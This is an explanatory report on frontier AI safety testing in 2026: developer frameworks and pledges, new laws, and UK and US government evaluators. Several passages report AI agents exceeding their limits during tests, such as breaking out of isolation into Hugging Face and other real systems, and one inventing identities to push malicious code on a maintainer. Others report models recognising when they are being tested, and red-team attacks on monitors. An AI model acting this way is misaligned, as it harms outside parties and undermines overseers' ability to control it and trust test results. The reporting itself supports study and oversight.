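The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) notes that models sometimes recognise a test and act differently. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

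### When tests reached real systems

As the previous section described, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections in its public products. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents, but the isolation failed.

OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but it had not extended this monitoring to the tests involved. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because staff improved the monitors after they knew what to look for.

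An internal OpenAI team had also noticed in late May that an agent had gained forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs like this. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 5 August OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

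The break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Most of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

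The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover it. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It later disclosed a fourth case, according to Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*

Meta had a similar problem when a configuration error in an external test gave one of its models unintended internet access, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*.

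UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test in July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

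AISI accepts that the test's design contributed to the failures. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no dedicated monitor watching the test. Its general security monitoring detected the problem. AISI specialises in testing and has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain failures like these.

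The rates were very different: about 1 run in 12 at AISI and 1 in 23,500 at Anthropic. They reflect the set-ups more than the models, because AISI had opened the internet to every agent. But a small test can easily miss a failure as rare as Anthropic's, since a tester who ran 100 tests at that rate would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing even one. The formula for failed attempts also assumes that runs are independent, and at both OpenAI and AISI some agents used what others had left behind.

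All three organisations have tightened their procedures. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it is adding live monitoring, as well as checks that each task has a proper solution. OpenAI requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic is checking its outside suppliers more rigorously.

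However, tighter containment can weaken elicitation because it takes tools away from the model. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to balance the two. As a compromise, AISI controls which parts of the network an agent can reach, which seems better than allowing full access or none.

### Why testing only before release is too late

A developer that tests only before release assumes that the danger begins with release. The model that drove the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it. The model first used forbidden channels in May, during training.

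Developers therefore need some assurance before they give a model tools and a hard task, even though the test is meant to measure what the model can do. They have to set up the containment before they have the results, so they must design it for a more capable model than they expect. AISI now recommends assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and limiting in advance the damage it could do.

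A pre-release result also applies only to the set-up the developer tested. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT. A test of the unprotected model may therefore greatly exaggerate the risk from the public product, but testing only the product would reveal little about what the unprotected model might do inside the company.

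Uncertainty remains after a model is released. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that on 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, several of them during regular use. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. Even so, when developers discover a new kind of failure, they should search old test records for it and correct any published results that it undermines.

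## Have developers kept their promises, and what does the law now require?

Most of the large developers have published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but several other signatories still had not done so ten months after the deadline. By mid-2026, four leading developers had also weakened their versions of the promise to stop. Lawmakers have turned some of the promises into legal duties, but these mostly require developers to publish information rather than meet a safety standard.

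### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google gave the public free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called an "experimental" release. It published nothing that day about how it had tested the model for safety. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, lists what happened next:

- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental.
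- On 9 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through testing before release. Google did not answer direct questions about whether UK AISI had taken part.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google published a model card with a "Preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. The technical reports it published up to June did not name them either, or say whether any government was involved.

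On 29 August, 63 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) relies on Google's promises to assess models "before deploying" them, to provide "public transparency", and to disclose "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part. The signatories asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each model which outside bodies had tested it and when.

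The complaint about testing before deployment is hard to prove because Paragraph I of the commitments sets no date for publishing a risk assessment. If Google's spokesperson was right, the company complied with the paragraph's wording. PauseAI claims only that Google violated its spirit.

The complaint about outsiders' role in testing is stronger. Paragraph VIII would have let Google say that no government took part, but Google gave reporters no answer. Although the paragraph does not require a separate explanation for every model, as Google could point out, a general description of company policy would not have shown whether a government had examined what PauseAI considered arguably the most capable model then available.

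Google's weakest defence was that the release was experimental. The label may warn users to expect faults, but it doesn't keep a dangerous ability from people who want to misuse it.

None of this shows that Google skipped outside testing. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still sharing models with government testing bodies in the US and UK. The best-supported charge is that Google kept the public uninformed for several weeks. It has since published more, including a section on independent testing in its report on Gemini 4 Argon.

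### Missing frameworks

Some breaches of the Seoul commitments are easier to establish, such as missing the February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six signatories had still not published one when SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, carried out the study later that year: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported in its *AI Safety Index* that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

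xAI did publish a framework, but its conduct did not match it. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. A draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. When xAI issued the final version in August, the thresholds were gone. There may have been a good reason for the change, but a company that removes a limit just after its own model has passed it needs to explain why.

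### Three ways of scoring developers

Individual cases can mislead, because reporters and campaigners pay more attention to some companies than to others. Three studies instead each apply a single set of criteria to many companies. Their scores differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, covering the fifteen that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The SaferAI study scored the text of twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on their safety practices more broadly.

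| | White House study | Framework study | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it scores** | Evidence of conduct in companies' own publications | The text of published frameworks | Practices and policies, as experts judge them |
| **Criteria** | 30 yes/no indicators | 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators in six domains |
| **Weighting** | Every indicator counts equally | The researchers weight criteria by importance; four areas count equally | Each expert decides within a domain; the six domains count equally |
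| **Evidence** | Up to 31 December 2024 | Frameworks only | Up to 3 June 2026 |
| **Highest** | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| **Google or Google DeepMind** | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| **Lowest** | Apple, 13.3% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

For the White House study, researchers split the eight commitments into indicators that used the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues. The companies' average score was 53%.

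A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A score of zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate proof, though the company may still have done the work. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights, an area where some secrecy is reasonable. Scores can also overstate what a company did, as when several received full marks for watermarking audio and images because they did not make models that produce either.

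Under equal weighting, a commitment also counts for more if the researchers could divide it into many indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and red-teaming has three, so a company could fail every red-teaming indicator and still score 90%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risks named in the commitment, and only those two had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Google scored 76.7% without showing either.

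SaferAI's researchers compared AI developers' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. That partly reflects a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But companies could raise their scores to 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best existing provision on each point.

The study scores firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider". Google DeepMind's highest score was 27%, for how it would treat risks, and its lowest was 12%, for governance. The study came before the company added its short section on governance.

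SaferAI had helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi company. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

For the AI Safety Index, the experts graded each company in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, the domain that covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift studies and outside testing. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F.

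The overall grade is a less direct measure of testing, because it also depends on watermarking, user privacy, military contracts and much else. Two of the indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A developer can oppose such a ban and still test its models well. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, which it lets people download and modify. That objection is fair for some safeguards, but not for capability tests.

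### Why a good text is not good conduct

The framework study ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The SaferAI researchers explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on wording that left the company free to decide. The two rankings can both be right, because the index also counts what the companies have tested and published, where Google DeepMind has more to show.

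Outsiders can use a score of a company's written commitments to see what they could hold the company to, but not whether it will comply, as xAI's model card showed. Such a score can also underrate a careful company that writes little down.

Scores for companies' conduct rest almost entirely on evidence from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are true and cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before Anthropic found that tests of its own had escaped isolation. A company that had carefully documented its evaluations would have looked good in June even if the isolation around them was failing.

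None of the three scores measures how well a company carried out its tests. A developer can satisfy a criterion on capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch anything, and the SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their method would not detect this.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest of the frameworks in the SaferAI study. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

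Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer might not make the world safer. If the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its influence over how the technology developed. This argument has some force, because stopping alone may prevent little harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

The argument is weaker where the danger comes from the developer's own model. A system that breaks out of its test environment can damage outside organisations whether or not a competitor has a similar one. The argument also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how far ahead it is, and in a close race that estimate will usually favour continuing. The new condition removes the promise to pause when keeping it would set the developer back, which is when the promise is most useful.

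The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and said that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

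Later events count against Russell's claim, at least for one company. OpenAI interrupted training in August and again in September 2026, and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so after the text of its framework had become weaker, which is another reason not to infer a company's conduct from its framework. But OpenAI made those pauses voluntarily, after serious failures.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. Anthropic published its change and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, but the Seoul promise to stop has no exception for a company with a close competitor. Anthropic has not yet said that it has a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough, so nobody can point to a clear breach.

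By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. As the index points out, each made this conditional on other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

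### Which promises have become law?

Companies cannot rewrite a statute the way they can a voluntary pledge. The laws passed so far draw heavily on the frameworks and vary in how much actual testing they require.

| Law or plan | Status in December 2026 | Testing and outside review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
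| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and summarise their risk assessments at release | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced on 10 November 2026; not yet law | Developers would have to allow independent evaluation | "Significant", with no amount set |

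The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to test. It applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that it gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal while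 qualified evaluators are so scarce.

Much of this material goes to the regulator, not the public. That makes sense for results too sensitive to publish safely, but outsiders will have to trust the AI Office to read them critically. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined at most €300 million.

**California.** SB 53 makes the Seoul promise to publish a framework a legal duty for large developers, and it covers risks from models used inside the company as well as from released ones. The report that accompanies a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the act, like the Seoul commitments, doesn't require developers to use any.

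If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today, it could not lawfully wait three weeks to publish its report. Google might still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, because the act makes an exception for giving a model to others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. But a free release to the general public would be hard to fit into that exception.

California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework's wording matter more, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a particular uplift study before each release can be fined for skipping it, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" probably can't be fined for the same omission. The SaferAI researchers note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for these companies,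 at 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as large.

California legislators have also considered who should check AI models. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, but would not require developers to hire an auditor. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

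**New York and Illinois.** Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act largely follows California's but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its index, it counted Illinois SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

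Australia's plan for mandatory protections followed a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files linked to an older Medicare data portal. The public learned of the incident only in late September, according to iTnews. In November the government announced that it would legislate for these protections and proposed a new regulator to enforce them, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

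Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed duties for all frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, wherever they are based. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation, keep security controls in place throughout development, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to new standards.

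A duty to allow evaluation could go further than California's duty to describe it, because a company could not comply by reporting that no evaluation had taken place. Much depends on who may demand access and whether they can do so before release. The government has not decided either question, nor when the rules will start or which companies they will cover. It also has to decide whether it can punish a company using information that the company volunteers in an incident report. Protection would encourage companies to report early, but if it is too broad, a developer could avoid punishment for careless testing by reporting it.

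### The gap in US federal law

Congress has not passed a general duty to test frontier models, and an executive order on early access lets developers decline. But the federal government can still stop a release by other means. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order its suspension, citing national security. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to NDTV. Such an order works much faster than a fine, but a developer cannot prepare for it by meeting a known standard.

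The November 2026 elections made AI legislation more likely, though still not easy to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto of a federal proposal such as the FRONTIER Act would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

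Wiblin sees more hope for narrower measures that might attract large majorities in both parties, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches". A company could comply with all of these without testing a model before release, though whistleblowers and incident reports might reveal that it had skipped testing.

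## What do governments test, and how do they depend on developers?

Most of the laws now in force require developers to publish documents, but not to give officials a model to test. The British and US governments have to ask a developer for access if they want to test a frontier model before release, and the developer may decline. UK AISI and CAISI do most of this testing.

### From agreement to publication

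Before a government tests a model, it makes an agreement with the developer, as the US government did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing centre but kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department said it had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The reported terms do not include a minimum testing period, a list of models that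 companies must hand over, or a duty to publish the results.

UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Their scope varies. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, while its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

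AISI tests only some new models. It wrote in 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it tests models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

The access testers get determines what they can learn. Testers who use the public interface face the same refusals and filters as any customer, so they can test the safeguards but may underestimate the model's capabilities. Testers who get an unreleased version can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. However, the developer can keep training the model after handing over that version, so the final one may differ. AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used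 a "pre-release snapshot".

To measure dangerous capabilities, testers need a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems* reports that AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions before they set a model difficult tasks. AISI's Control Red Team also attacks the monitors that frontier developers use internally to watch their models, which it could hardly do without the companies' help.

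Even with good access to a model, government testers can have too little time to test it properly. AISI's full sequence of tests takes several weeks, so a developer that supplies a model ten days before launch effectively rules out full red teaming or an uplift study.

The testers send their findings to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards before launch. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also reach national security partners and other countries, and help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, so the company decides whether to deploy it.

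AISI publishes many of its results, though sometimes only after the model is on sale. It published one of its main findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

### What UK AISI's tests have added

In April 2026 AISI tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model continued the steady improvement over earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better than they had on multi-step attack simulations. Soon afterwards AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was one of the strongest models it had seen and the second to complete one of these simulations.

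Results on the simulations can change faster than results on the single challenges because failure at one step may end the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model cannot retry, it will complete about 35% of its attacks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time will complete about 74%. A rise of seven percentage points on single challenges therefore more than doubles the number of completed attacks, and a developer that relied on single challenges could miss an important change.

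Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after the Mythos test.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the best argument for a second tester. In OpenAI's own test, built around the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. AISI used a different simulation, in which the models could carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) without being asked to. In that simulation, Astra behaved worse than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the attack rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

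Both results can be right, because a model may become much safer in the situation its developer worried about and still exceed its instructions in another. By a standard calculation, about 43 independent runs of each model would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one AISI found. But neither percentage is an estimate of how often the public version of Astra would attack anyone, since AISI's targets were simulated and the public version has its classifiers on.

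A government can also put rival companies' models through the same test. A developer could do this with public models, but readers would have reason to wonder whether it had chosen a test that favoured its own. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. On its cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap also matters for closed models, because restricting a dangerous ability delays access to it only until an open-weight model catches up.

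AISI studies some questions that companies have no obvious commercial reason to fund. In October 2026 it examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it appears to. AISI also studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. That safeguard worked, but further training could sometimes undo it.

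AISI's July 2026 testing incident showed that government testers also have weaknesses. In April, AISI had put an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform to see what it could discover. Despite the first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can detect that a safety institute is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

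### Advice that developers can decline

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It sets out the problems AISI thinks frontier developers now face, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how AISI will work with industry and others to develop those practices. AISI can only recommend them, because it is not a regulator.

There is a reasonable case for this approach, since testing methods change within months and a company may be more open with a body that cannot fine it. But a recommendation is weakest when following it would make a developer miss a launch date, which is also when it would matter most.

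The same day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI could use these reports to decide what to test for next, but they are no substitute for a right to examine a model before an incident or near miss occurs.

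### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), described the signed version as scaled back and called its voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

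The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

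The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding software vulnerabilities and distributing repairs, so part of the purpose is to fix American systems before attackers can use the same model.

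The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public about two weeks after giving it to its first group of cyber defenders. On that schedule, a government that used the full 30 days would have received the model about six weeks before the public did. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only a weekend would also be within the framework.

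The order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The benchmark and the threshold are classified, so the public cannot tell which models the government considers dangerous enough to cover. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners either. She also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

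Keeping the test itself secret is easy to justify, because a published set of hacking tasks would soon end up in training data and might show attackers what to attempt. Those reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Chosen companies get early use of a powerful model, so rivals that were not chosen should be able to find out why.

Liu proposes that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, publish those criteria. She would also have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers.

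### CAISSI without a director

The order does not mention CAISSI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. Days after Trump signed it, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the centre was still testing models internally. White House officials also had the centre remove the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some people in the administration complained that the order had assigned CAISSI's existing work to a new group.

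The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politics could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and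 money.

Government agencies have still published some material. A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on AISI's website in July. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during the training or testing of AI agents. The document draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

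The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that developers should assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should restrict agents' network access, build ways to stop them quickly, and assess the risks before starting a training run or an evaluation. This is useful advice after the summer's break-ins, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

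OpenAI has lobbied for more money and support for CAISI, the centre that tests its models. A developer has good commercial reasons to prefer a technical body it knows to security officials who might delay a launch without explanation, so OpenAI's support doesn't show whether the centre is strict enough.

### When Washington came before London

In September 2026 de Zoete told Parliament that AISI had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to certain US organisations. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

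A senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the policy if American testers finished with Astra first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

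Politico described the policy as a request, while Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked access for testers outside the US. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, since the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend one of the company's models in June.

The administration reversed its position in October and again let developers give AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Google had already given Argon to its first outside users, so at least some of this testing took place after a limited release.

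Narayan said he was confident about future access, but in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* he also cautioned that a country relying on another's technology should not assume any arrangement will last. His caution seems justified. Although AISI has more than 100 technical staff and, according to Bloomberg, is the best-funded government AI body in the world, for several weeks it could not get access to a model. The US government has authority over most of the leading developers but spends far less on its testing centre than the UK does on AISI.

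### Legal powers and joint tests

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Union's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if a developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The EU therefore has a stronger right to investigate than Britain or the US, but it has no routine system of pre-deployment testing, because Article 92 does not require developers to submit each new model before launch.

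Australia may go further if its planned duty to allow independent evaluation becomes law. The government announced the plan alongside an official review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website. One of the review's 18 recommendations was that the government consider mandatory reporting deadlines for such incidents, according to Piper Alderman.

Countries without their own access to frontier models can learn from those that have it. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information about the models' abilities and to make staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

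A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dates from 2024. AISI lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their software, token budgets or marking. An institute testing alone might never notice that its result depended on one of these choices.

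The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, when it also completed its first guidance on best practice. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they are of little use to an institute without a model to test. The closest cooperation on unreleased models has been between two members, the British and American institutes, which in late 2024 jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

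### How government and developer tests compare

| | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat knowledge** | Knows how it trained the model and how customers use it | Can use classified information about weapons and hostile groups |
| **Access** | Every version, from training onwards | Usually what the developer supplies; open-weight models after release |
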